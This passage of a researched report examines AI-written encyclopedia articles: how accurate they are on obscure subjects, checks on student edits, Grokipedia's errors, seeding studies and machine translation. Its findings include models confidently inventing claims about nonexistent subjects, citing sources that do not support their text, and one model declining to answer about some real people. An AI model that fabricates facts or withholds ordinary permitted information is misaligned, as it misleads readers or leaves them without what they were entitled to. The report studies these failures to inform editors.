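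To check the articles, the researchers split a sample of them into separate claims, up to ten per article. They searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that anything the model had made up couldn't affect the search, and another language model compared each claim with that evidence. Wikipedia had pages on 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects. For those, its text supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did neither for 30.5%. The share of supported claims fell with distance from the starting point, Bush, from 94% at one link to 56% at six.

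The 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page are closer to the Velna. Selected websites, including other encyclopedias and government sites, had usable evidence on 311 of them. Those sites supported 57.6% of the claims about these 311 subjects and contradicted 0.6%. The percentages exclude the other 122 subjects, so the results for missing subjects as a whole could well be worse.

Saeed and Razniewski's figures don't quite establish their conclusion that the model's main problem is claims nobody can check, rather than errors. A source could contradict the claim that an Ottoman bridge crosses the Velna only if it discussed the river's bridges, and for an obscure river no such source may exist. Contradictions would therefore be rare whether the model knew a lot about obscure subjects or was making things up. Taking the figures at face value, the share of false claims could be anywhere from about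 1% to 32% in the first sample and from about 1% to 42% in the second. Saeed and Razniewski's later paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), concedes that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention. It also warns that some articles may describe subjects that do not exist or merge different places with the same name.

A chatbot asked to write 600 words on the Velna from memory might correctly put it in Albania and say it flows into the Drin, since most rivers in that area do. It would have to guess the length, and might choose a reasonable figure for a mountain stream, such as 28 kilometres. The rest of the article could mention trout, an Ottoman bridge, and orchards that the river irrigates. If there were a better-known Velna in Latvia, the article might also put a Latvian town on the Albanian river's banks. As with the invented history of the American hamlet, some of this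 could be true, but nobody could check it.

In a smaller test, Saeed and Razniewski prompted the model to list the facts it was reasonably confident of before writing the article. The share of unverifiable claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4%, while the cost rose by about a third. Letting the model reason for longer made the articles less accurate, apparently because the model added more speculative detail.

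This method is attractive because it is cheap. Generating the whole collection cost about $3,500, which is well under a cent per article and less than a thousandth of the cost of a WikiCrow gene article. The least reliable method is therefore also the most affordable for anyone who wants to fill a large gap quickly.

### How researchers have tested these systems

Reeves and Simperl looked at how 51 studies published since 2014 evaluated their automatically generated text. Some studies used more than one method, so the counts for each method add up to more than 51.

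In 44 of the studies, the researchers used computed scores, mostly of how closely the wording of the generated text matched that of an existing one. Such scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they are a poor measure of accuracy. An article that gave the Velna's length as 32 kilometres would score almost the same as one that gave it as 23. The scores also don't show whether a text meets Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality.

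In ten studies, the people who judged the text were mainly students or paid online workers, and were not chosen for their experience of Wikipedia. Only four studies consulted experienced editors. The two groups can disagree, as in one study of suggested section headings, where the editors' ratings differed significantly from the paid workers' because the editors also considered what a suitable section would be.

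In seven studies, researchers posted generated text to Wikipedia and watched what happened to it. This comes closest to a real test, since editors who had no part in the research decide what to keep. But an article that nobody changes may be good or may have had no readers. Editors removed some of the generated text because it copied sentences from copyrighted sources. The researchers behind the Hindi articles on scientists posted from an anonymous account, so editors could not easily have known that a program had written the text. Reeves and Simperl want a note on the article's discussion page to record what AI contributed.

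They also suggest that newer studies of large language models may have come too late for their review. More recent work has more often involved people with relevant knowledge, such as STORM's ten editors and FutureHouse's experts. But comparing a generated article with a human one requires a human article to exist, so Shao and colleagues chose their subjects from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, and FutureHouse chose genes with developed articles. A search will find plenty on these subjects. Saeed and Razniewski did test subjects that Wikipedia lacks, but only with a model that could not search. None of these tests shows how well a system that searches would do on something like the Velna.

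The languages studied are just as unrepresentative. Only 12 of the 51 studies covered any language besides English, and only three covered more than two languages. The research therefore provides little information about many of the editions missing the most articles. Editors of some of these editions, including African-language ones, also struggle to find sources in their own language.

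## How often AI-written articles are wrong

In recent tests of the better models, about 1% to 7% of the claims in AI-written texts contradict a reliable source. Checkers usually find more claims that they can neither confirm nor refute, as in the articles GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, so none of these tests gives a single error rate.

### A month of checking footnotes

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes the fullest check of AI text in Wikipedia itself. It covered the students and academics brought in by Wiki Education, who make up about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. In 2025 Sage Ross ran the 3,078 articles that these newcomers had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 articles, or about 6%. None dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the flagged share grew term by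 term after it.

About half the organisation's staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with the sources they cited. They had expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the articles, or about a dozen. The main problem was sentences that the cited source did not support. More than two-thirds of the articles had at least one, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

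The repairs took staff far longer than the newcomers probably spent writing. Staff moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to stubs where the subject was notable but the text mostly failed verification, and proposed some for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of the proposed deletions, including some for articles that staff considered entirely made up. Staff concluded that checking an AI-written article takes much longer than researching and writing one from scratch. If that holds generally, using a chatbot to fill a gap shifts the work to whoever checks the article and increases it.

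From autumn 2025 Pangram scanned new contributions almost as they arrived, and the organisation emailed anyone whose text it flagged. Pangram raised 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, but only 314 of them concerned live articles. Most of the rest came from early exercises such as choosing an article to work on. Some of those were false alarms, because the program handles bibliographies and outlines poorly. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to articles, but only 5% did.

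By mid-2026 Pangram was flagging just above 10% of the student programme's work, down from a peak in spring 2025, according to Wiki Education. Some of that fall may come from students hiding their use of AI better, but the organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. The text it still catches seems no more reliable than before. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told a Wiki Education panel in September 2026 that he could always find some claims in his students' flagged work that the cited sources didn't support.

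### Compared with human writers

Staff reviewed only the flagged articles, so their results do not show how often student articles without AI text fail the same test. The FutureHouse study of gene articles offers a rough comparison, because experts also judged statements from Wikipedia. About 15% of those statements contradicted their sources, went beyond them or had no support in any of them. If such errors fell at random, about four out of five articles with ten statements would contain at least one. A failed claim in two-thirds of the flagged articles is therefore no worse than one might expect from human writers. But at a 15% error rate, almost no articles would have nearly every footnote fail by chance.

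The flagged articles are also a skewed sample, because Pangram is most likely to catch text pasted straight from a chatbot. A student who drafted with a model, checked each sentence against the source and rewrote the result might never appear in the figures. The review therefore provides good evidence about pasted chatbot text but little about more careful uses.

Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University are studying the same students' edits with Ross and Robert Cummings of the University of Mississippi. They ran student work from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through Pangram without giving it any dates, and it classified all of it as human-written, so false alarms on ordinary prose seem rare. The team is also looking at article quality, but the results Wiki Education has reported so far cover how often Pangram flags text and give little evidence of how much of the text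 is wrong.

The best-known test of Wikipedia's own accuracy dates from 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of articles on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In 42 usable pairs, the experts found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). They judged four errors in each encyclopedia to be serious. Britannica disputed the results. The experts judged the facts but not the footnotes, so the study does not measure failed verification. It also tested established scientific subjects, which are among those Wikipedia covers best.

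### How much new text is AI-written

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used two detectors to estimate how many recently created articles came from AI. They set both to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. Up to about one percentage point of this could be false alarms, but the detectors also miss AI text, and Brooks and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

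Their estimate covers only whole new articles, not AI passages in existing ones, like those about the beetle. Some of Wiki Education's false leads came from such passages, when students copied a section of a live article to work on and Pangram flagged text that somebody else had added. The estimate is also two years old. Chatbot use has spread since then, but the English edition has banned most chatbot text, so the current share could be higher or lower.

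### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the largest AI-written encyclopedia with a substantial readership. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 it had more than 6 million. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes the articles. According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said the programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete".

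Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded almost the whole site within three days of its launch and compared it with the English Wikipedia. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though not on this study.) A notice on 56% of the articles said that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were copies too. The one on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's opening sentences, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996". Articles without the notice were typically about 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's.

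When Grokipedia launched, its articles matched only about 12% of those in the English Wikipedia, but that 12% received 69% of Wikipedia's page views. The early studies therefore mostly show how Grok handles popular subjects on which Wikipedia already had a decent article, rather than neglected ones.

Even there, Grokipedia cited worse sources than Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors rate frequently discussed sources, and 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations were to sources they class as generally unreliable, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Among articles without the notice, 11.7% of Grokipedia's versions cited at least one source that the editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of Wikipedia's. These figures are a better measure of the risk of error than of error itself, because an unreliable website can still give the right date of birth.

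Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in Grokipedia's versions against Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims, contradicted 1.8% and did neither for 19.1%. They also had GPT-5-mini write articles on the same subjects from memory. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims, contradicted 0.8% and did neither for 13.3%. But Grokipedia's articles averaged more than 7,000 words and GPT-5-mini's about 2,000, so Grok had more room for details that Wikipedia leaves out, which the test counts as unsupported even when they are correct. When Saeed and Razniewski checked against other websites, the gap in supported claims shrank from about seven percentage points to three.

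A low rate of contradiction can still mean many errors in a long article. Bill Adair, the American journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read the 5,600-word article about himself and counted 32 errors, one every 175 words. Only seven were details Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's article on Adair had 700 words and no errors, although he complained that it dwelt on trivial events and left out any criticism.

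Caulfield, who writes about fact-checking with AI, also warns against assuming that every AI error is a hallucination. For example, a second Grokipedia article, titled "Bill Adair", gave a baseball player and manager who died in 2002 the journalist's degree, career and Pulitzer Prize. Each of these facts was true of one of the two men, so Grok did not need to make any of them up. The article had so many errors that the journalist Adair could not count them.

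Other mistakes are in the citations. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. The source cited for his death was a magazine's 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, published four years earlier.

Two other people found a mix of accuracy and error in Grokipedia articles on subjects they know well. *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage found that the article about him got the basic facts of his life right but included falsehoods that he thought Grok had added to give it a conservative slant (*Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, 2026). *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), a blog post by a specialist in modern alliterative verse, a niche literary subject, reports no outright hallucinations and says that every quotation from Tolkien, Lewis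 and Auden was accurate, but calls the article "dangerously almost accurate" because of its subtler mistakes. Each of these is one person's reading of one or two articles, and people tend to write about articles that annoy or surprise them.

Most of these findings concern Grokipedia's first version. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), all the earlier studies used version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2. Shorter articles probably contain fewer errors each, but their individual sentences may not be more reliable.

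Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. They suggest changes through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. In the first few months, half of the decisions took about three minutes or less, which is enough time to search the web but not to find a book. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that this process stopped on about 24 April 2026. Its data cover 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and include no decisions from the following three months. 13,002 suggestions were still waiting, including one to add that SpaceX had gone public in June.

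They also checked whether Grok was still changing the articles without showing it. None of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from both before and after 24 April had changed. Before the halt, the system had accepted 76.5% of suggested factual updates, so many of the pending ones were probably worth making. The public log doesn't reliably show what had been fixed by then, because a mass rewrite in March seems to have relabelled accepted edits as rejected, even where the articles still included them. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair, so errors that readers had reported stayed in place for five months on a site that chatbots also cite.

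### Why models know less about obscure subjects

A subject that appears in only a few documents, like the beetle, barely affects a model's internal numbers during training.

Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often subjects appeared in training text and compared the counts with how accurately models answered trivia questions about them. The models were far more accurate on subjects that appeared often.

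When a model is wrong about an obscure subject, it also tends to be further from the correct answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines questions that two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, answered wrongly while giving their answer a probability of at least 95%. A model ranks every word it might write next, so researchers can check how highly it ranked the correct one. For well-known subjects, the correct answer was usually near the top, and fewer than 8.3% of correct answers fell outside the first hundred places. For obscure subjects, the median position was 42nd in Mistral-7B and 16th in Qwen-8B, and in Mistral-7B about a third of correct answers fell outside the first hundred. The models were equally confident in both cases, so readers cannot judge from an article's confident tone whether the model knew the subject.

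### Tests by popularity

Two tests from 2026 sorted subjects by popularity, and their results seem to conflict on whether models make more errors about obscure ones. The models could not search in either test.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked GPT-5 and two small models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, ranked by page views in the English Wikipedia. They split the answers into separate claims and had another model compare each claim with Wikipedia. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout to list facts about 600 subjects of all kinds, ranked by their number of Wikidata statements. They checked a sample of the facts against Wikipedia and other web pages.

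| Model and subjects | Supported claims, most popular | Middle | Least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, mixed subjects | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, mixed subjects | 63% | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout, mixed subjects | 54% | 53% | 51% |

GPT-5 was much less reliable on obscure subjects than on well-known ones, while the newer GPT-5.4 was about equally reliable on both. The newer model may be better, but I think the instructions explain more of the difference.

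Braslavski and colleagues asked for a full description of every subject, and GPT-5 made about 27 claims about an obscure river, almost as many as the 30 it made about a famous one. Giordano and Razniewski instead told the models that a little-known subject might yield only five or ten facts, and that they could return an empty list. As a result, GPT-5.4 covered less about obscure subjects, producing 24% of the facts in the reference texts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular.

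Another of Giordano and Razniewski's experiments supports this explanation. When they asked for longer lists, the share of claims that the references supported fell from 69% to between 49% and 55% for DeepSeek V3.2, and from 78% to between 71% and 73% for GPT-5.4. An encyclopedia article has an expected length, so asking for 600 words on the Velna repeats the conditions under which GPT-5 did badly.

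The table probably exaggerates the number of errors, especially for obscure subjects. A Wikipedia article on a minor river is short, and a true claim that it leaves out counts as unsupported. When Braslavski and colleagues gave the checking model more Wikipedia pages to compare with, GPT-5's gap between popular and obscure subjects shrank by a little under half. But this was mainly due to lower scores for popular subjects, perhaps because irrelevant passages made the checker less accurate. Scores for obscure subjects barely changed.

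A separate check that did not depend on long texts compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata. GPT-5 was off by 10% on average for the most popular rivers and 17% for the least popular. The two small models were off by 63% and 80% on the least popular. An error of 17% would make the 23-kilometre Velna about 19 or 27 kilometres long. Wikidata also has mistakes, and at the time gave the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles instead of 156. Where Wikidata was wrong, a correct answer would have been counted as an error.

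Obscure subjects are also more likely to share a name with something else. The English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found that duplicate names were more common among less popular subjects. Grok confused the two Bill Adairs in this way. Searching the web does not prevent the mistake, because a search for the name finds pages about both.

Neither test covered subjects that Wikipedia lacks. Braslavski and colleagues left out stubs, and Giordano and Razniewski required an article of at least 2,000 characters. Giordano and Razniewski came closest by testing models on 100 things that do not exist, including a "Valdora Strait" and a "Helios Prize for Digital Arts", for which the correct response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced 213 claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91. GPT-5.4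 also returned nothing for 32 out of 100 real people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is a side effect of safety training. For someone hoping to fill the gap in women's biographies, that would mean fewer false claims but also fewer articles.

There is less evidence about models that can search. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that giving models passages from Wikipedia helped most with questions about little-known subjects, but those subjects already had Wikipedia articles. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) put real users' questions to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that search did not consistently improve the answers. It judged fairness and safety as well as accuracy, and did not sort the questions by how obscure their subjects were.

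How much search helps with a neglected subject probably depends on what is free to read online. Grok did fairly well on alliterative verse, about which enthusiasts have published a good deal online. Wunsch told the Wiki Education panel that chatbots use free web pages more than authoritative books and paywalled research.

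## What an added article does for readers and later editors

People who add a rough article usually hope that readers will use it and that others will improve it. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by studying what happened after someone added text to Wikipedia. Readers do act on such text. Later editors also respond, but apparently not for long, and ready-made material seems to have discouraged later editors of a volunteer-built map.

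### Tourists and chemists

Spanish hotels have to record where their guests live, so the national statistics office knows how many nights Germans or Italians spend in a given city each month. In *Wikipedia Matters* (2020), Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues used these records to test whether Wikipedia articles change what readers do. They chose 60 medium-sized Spanish cities with fairly short pages in the French, German, Italian and Dutch editions. In August 2014, they randomly picked two of the four languages for each city and added about 2,000 characters (roughly two paragraphs) and a photo to its page in those languages. They translated most of the text, which covered sights and culture, from the Spanish edition.

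This design separates the effect of the text from the effect of other changes in a city. Suppose the researchers had expanded a city's German page but not its Italian one. A new festival would attract both Germans and Italians, so if only German visits rose, the longer page would probably be the cause.

In the Dutch edition, a single editor deleted all the additions within a day, and the researchers left those pages out of their main analysis. In the other three editions, 93% of the added text was still there about four months later. From May to October, visitors spent about 9% more nights in a city if the researchers had expanded its page in the visitors' language. The increase was about 33% for cities whose pages had been very short, and there was no effect for cities whose pages were already well developed.

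Views of the expanded Wikipedia pages rose by about 11%, while Google searches for the cities did not change, so the added text probably worked by bringing more readers to the pages. The 9% rise in hotel nights meant about 270 extra nights a month for a typical city. Hinnosaar and colleagues valued these stays at roughly €160,000 a year, for two paragraphs that cost a few hundred dollars at most. Some of these tourists would presumably have gone to another Spanish city otherwise, and the experiment was too small to show how many.

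The result measures how much readers rely on the text, not how much they benefit from it. Readers probably benefited in this case, because the added paragraphs came from pages that other Wikipedia editors had already accepted. If a language model had invented a Roman theatre for one of the cities, German readers could not easily have noticed, and some would probably have booked a room to see it. Readers seem to depend more on added text, whether true or false, when the page contained less beforehand.

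*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) tested whether adding missing Wikipedia articles influences scientists. The researchers listed chemistry topics from textbooks and course syllabuses at leading universities, and doctoral students checked which ones Wikipedia lacked. It covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47% of those at master's level. The students then wrote 43 articles on missing topics, for $100 each. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest.

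The researchers compared the wording of all 43 articles, both uploaded and held back, with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, giving more weight to rare words. Identical texts would score 100% and texts with no words in common 0%. The average score was only about 1.5%, since most chemistry papers have little to do with any one topic. As chemists moved on to other subjects, new papers became slightly less similar to the articles held back. Relative to this decline, their similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.033 percentage points.

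That is a tiny average over hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but the change was concentrated in papers close to the articles' subjects. Among the most similar 4% of papers, the uploaded articles increased the number by about 7%. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent, but this figure is rough because they scaled it up from one publisher's share of the market.

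The effect was strongest in the papers' introductions, where scientists explain how their work relates to other research, and weaker in the descriptions of methods. The uploaded articles also seem to have led chemists to the studies they cited. Those studies later received about 91% more citations than studies cited in the articles the researchers held back, though there were only about a hundred such studies and one of the three statistical methods found no significant difference.

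The influence was greatest in papers from the richest countries, with no measurable effect in those from the poorest, although scientists in poor countries often lack access to journals and might seem to have the most to gain from a free summary. Thompson and Hanley suggest that scientists there use Wikipedia less, or that an article helps most when its reader can also open the studies it cites.

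The experiment also included 45 articles on econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use. The chemistry articles drew more than thirty times as many views, and the econometrics articles had too few readers for any effect to show. This is a warning for anyone filling gaps, because many neglected subjects have audiences closer in size to that of econometrics than to that of chemistry. An article that hardly anyone opens does little good, though any errors in it also mislead few people directly.

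Thompson and Hanley point out that Wikipedia's influence on research could be harmful. If Wikipedia is less reliable than the source a chemist would otherwise have used, an error can pass into the chemist's paper and on to its readers. Specialists wrote the articles in their experiment, so it does not show how often this happens.

### The article as a seed

Many people defend rough articles as a starting point. Seeding means filling a shared reference work with ready-made content in the hope that people will build on it. Ramsey's census bot seeded the English Wikipedia with articles about American towns, and the discussion site Reddit seeded itself with fake user accounts.

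There are good reasons to expect an added article to grow. A longer page attracts more readers, some of whom become editors, and it may give them ideas for what to add. Wikipedia also notifies editors who watch a page when it changes. But an added article can also put people off, an effect known as crowding out. It may use up the easiest contributions or give the impression that somebody is already looking after the subject. Adding to a long article takes more care than adding to a short one. Four studies have tried to measure which effects are stronger, and their results conflict.

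The only randomised test is a follow-up to the Spanish experiment, *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2020), which tracked the 180 French, German and Italian pages for four years. In the first two years, the expanded pages had about 0.11 more editors a month than the others, or one extra editor every nine months. The pages had few editors to begin with, so this was an increase of about a third. The difference disappeared in the third and fourth years.

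Most of the extra edits only changed the text that the researchers had added. The expanded pages stayed about 2,000 characters longer than they would otherwise have been. They didn't grow noticeably faster, even though the typical expanded page was still only half as long as the Spanish-language one after the experiment.

With 180 pages, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the added text made pages grow 13% more over four years, and a lower chance if the effect was smaller. The estimated effect was 2.6%, with a plausible range from 7% less growth to 12% more. The extra editing in the first two years is also uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes examined. In the version published in 2021, Hinnosaar and colleagues rule out a four-year effect on quality of more than four points on their rating scale, which is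 less than a fifth of what the added text itself contributed.

*Content Growth and Attention Contagion in Information Networks* (Zhu, Walker and Muchnik, 2018) compares 2,766 articles that Wiki Education's students had expanded in 2016 with similar articles that no student had touched. In the six months after the courses ended, the students' articles drew 12% more views, 3.6 more edits and two more editors than the others. The gains were larger where students had written more. Articles that were already long gained fewer edits, and articles that had been unpopular gained the most readers.

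In a 2021 dissertation that includes the study, Zhu reports that most of the new readers came from outside Wikipedia, probably through search engines. A smaller part came through links from other articles. Some of the new readers also followed links to other articles, so a group of connected articles could attract more readers than the same number on unrelated subjects.

Students and their teachers chose which articles to work on, so the study's results depend on how well the comparison articles match. Zhu and colleagues matched them by age, length and popularity, but if a subject was about to attract interest for other reasons, the students' additions could still appear to have caused it. The researchers also counted all edits together, so some of the 3.6 edits may have been repairs to the students' work.

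Aaltonen and Seiler (2016), in *Cumulative Growth in User-Generated Content Production*, examined Wikipedia's ordinary editing history and found that longer articles tend to attract more editing. By their estimate, an extra 10,000 characters attract roughly 0.2 more editors a week. They then simulated the effect over time and found 45% more content. The simulation assumes that the early boost keeps compounding, which did not happen on the Spanish pages. Observational data are also harder to interpret than an experiment, because a news event can lead one person to lengthen an article and another to edit it without either influencing the other.

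The most discouraging result comes from OpenStreetMap, a free world map edited by volunteers. They imported road data from the US Census Bureau, but because of an oversight, only about 60% of American counties received the complete census map, and the rest received less complete versions. *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* (Nagaraj, 2021) compares the two groups using more than 350 million contributions. Counties that started with the fuller map received fewer contributions afterward and had lower quality in the long run. According to Hinnosaar and colleagues, their error rate was about 10% higher after ten years. But densely populated urban areas benefited from the fuller map, and it did not discourage the most committed volunteers anywhere.

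Nagaraj's explanation is that people look after what they have made. Someone who draws a town's first roads may feel responsible for them and keep them up to date, but someone who finds the roads already drawn has less reason to care. Nagaraj advises managers of such projects that they "might be better served by withholding some pre-existing information", so that volunteers have something to build. In a mailing-list post, Frederik Ramm, an OpenStreetMap contributor, described a long argument between those who feared that imports would stunt local mapping groups and those who expected imports to start them. He wrote that neither side had proof until Nagaraj's study.

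| Study | What somebody added | Extra editors a month per 2,000 characters | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinnosaar and colleagues | Translated text on Spanish cities | 0.11, for two years | No sizable growth in four years |
| Zhu and colleagues | Students' text | 0.21, for six months | Not measured |
| Aaltonen and Seiler | Ordinary Wikipedia edits | 0.18 | 45% more content, in a simulation |
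| Nagaraj | Fuller census maps | Fewer (no comparable figure) | Lower quality after ten years |

### Why the results differ

The Wikipedia studies agree more than they seem to. All of them found that added text brings a few more editors early on, and their estimates are similar in size. They disagree about what happens later, and only the Spanish experiment followed randomly chosen pages for years. It also shows why more editing may not make a page grow, since people can edit a page many times without adding much.

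The stage an article has reached may also matter. Hinnosaar and colleagues set this out in a small model in which editors arrive one after another and each decides how much to add. An editor's contribution, x, is

x = (α + β)/γ + μ(X)

or nothing, if that comes out negative. Here α is how much the editor values a better page, β is the personal satisfaction of contributing, and γ is how quickly the work becomes a burden. X is the amount of text already there, and μ(X) is how much that text encourages or discourages the editor.

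To illustrate μ with invented numbers, suppose a page has 3,000 characters, somebody seeds it with 2,000 more, and 40 editors then arrive who would each normally add 100. If existing text doesn't affect how much they add, the seeded page stays 2,000 characters ahead of an identical page without the seed. If every 1,000 characters on the page prompt each editor to add 10 more, the lead grows to about 2,980. If the same text prompts each editor to add 10 fewer, the lead shrinks to about 1,340.

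The lead on the Spanish pages stayed about the same. Existing text may therefore have had no effect on later editors, or its encouraging and discouraging effects may have cancelled out. Hinnosaar and colleagues think existing text probably encourages editors on a new page and discourages them on a nearly complete one. Their estimates were better for the weaker pages, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kane and Ransbotham's research on Wikipedia's medical articles also found that added content attracted contributors to incomplete articles, and that this effect could disappear once an article was complete.

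Crowding out of this kind can erase a seed's lead, but it can't make the seeded page worse than an unseeded one. Nagaraj's result must therefore have another cause, such as the loss of ownership, which is more plausible for a map than for a Wikipedia article. OpenStreetMap shows who edited each street or building, while a Wikipedia article doesn't show who wrote each sentence. People who use the map also have a personal reason to correct it, because a wrong turn wastes their time.

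These findings point in opposite directions for a subject that has no article. If seeds work best on the emptiest pages, a new article should do better than the additions to the Spanish cities did. None of the four studies tested this, since the Spanish pages already existed and Zhu and colleagues excluded articles that students had created. But a seed can attract editors only where potential editors exist. The fuller census map helped in dense cities, where there were many potential mappers, and did harm elsewhere. Most neglected subjects resemble the rural counties in having few potential contributors, so a new article on one of them will quite possibly stay as its first author left it.

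### How errors accumulate

None of the four studies tested text full of errors. The Spanish text was a translation of accepted material, and the students wrote theirs years before ChatGPT. The census maps contained mistakes, and according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, the import that volunteers completed in 2007 still needs a lot of cleanup. But Nagaraj compared more complete maps with less complete ones, so the study does not show how volunteers respond to mistakes.

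The Spanish pages give a rough idea of how many errors later editors would fix in an AI-written article. Before the experiment, 74% of edits to these pages added fewer than 100 characters, and most Wikipedia edits fix things like spelling and formatting. An editor can correct the grammar of a false sentence without noticing that it is false. The added text also brought fewer than three extra editors per page over two years. Even if each had removed one false claim, an AI-written article with ten would still have had at least seven, unless the page's usual editors caught some.

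Whether errors pile up across a whole reference work depends on how quickly they arrive and how quickly people fix them. Suppose that r new errors arrive each month, and that editors fix a fraction c of the existing ones each month. If there are E errors now, there will be E + r − cE next month. The number stops changing when arrivals equal repairs, so that r = cE. The stock of errors therefore settles at

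E = r/c

If articles gain 500 new errors a month and editors fix 25% of the existing errors each month, the number of errors settles at 2,000, because a quarter of 2,000 is 500. If editors fix only 1% a month, it settles at 50,000. The average error lasts 1/c months, where c is the fraction fixed each month, which is four months in the first case and more than eight years in the second.

A low repair rate takes a long time to show its full effect. Starting from no errors, the stock would develop like this:

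| Time since the errors began arriving | 25% fixed each month | 1% fixed each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,900 | 5,700 |
| 5 years | 2,000 | 22,600 |
| 20 years | 2,000 | 45,500 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 50,000 |

After a year, the slow-repair encyclopedia has three times as many errors as the other, but it is heading for 25 times as many, so an early review could make the problem look manageable. Stopping the additions would not solve it quickly. If editors banned the new text after one year, about 5,000 errors would remain a year later at the 1% repair rate, compared with about 60 at the 25% rate.

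The studies above did not measure c, but it is surely far lower for the beetle's article than for one on a famous building. In a language edition with almost no editors, it may be close to zero.

The share of errors that editors fix each month also varies with the kind of error. Suppose that 400 of the 500 monthly errors are conspicuous, such as a broken reference, and that editors fix 25% of those each month. The other 100 are plausible false statements with real footnotes, and editors fix 1% of them. The number of unfixed conspicuous errors levels off at 1,600, and the number of plausible ones at 10,000. Plausible errors are only a fifth of the new errors, but they eventually make up about 86% of those that readers encounter. For the same reason, better models would help less than one might expect if they mainly eliminated the conspicuous errors.

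A seed might raise c by bringing in more readers and editors. If repairs rose by a third, as editing did on the Spanish pages, c would go from 1% to about 1.33%, and the stock would settle at 37,500 instead of 50,000. The stock would fall that far only if the increase lasted, but on the Spanish pages it faded after two years.

The model's assumption that repairs keep pace with the stock of errors may also be too optimistic. Volunteers have limited time, and AI-written articles are slow to check. If the available editors can fix at most 300 errors a month while 500 arrive, the stock grows by 200 a month. It would stop growing only if fewer errors arrived or more people checked the articles.

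## Machine translation in small-language Wikipedias

An article missing from a small Wikipedia often exists in a larger one, where somebody has already found the facts and sources. Translating it therefore looks safer than asking a chatbot to write from memory, but many of the people who do this can't read the result, and small editions have few editors to catch mistakes. In the error-stock model, the repair rate in these editions is close to zero, so almost every error stays.

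### How a machine-translated article is made

Wikipedia's own translation tool, Content Translation, shows the original article on one side of the screen and the new one on the other. When the user clicks on a paragraph, the tool fills in a machine translation, if one is available for that language, and carries over links and footnotes where it can. The user should then correct the paragraph before publishing.

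Content Translation also measures how much of the machine's text the user has changed. It can show a warning or block publication if that amount is too low, and each language edition can adjust the limit. This measure doesn't show whether the translation is correct, so a user who doesn't know the language could pass by swapping a few words around.

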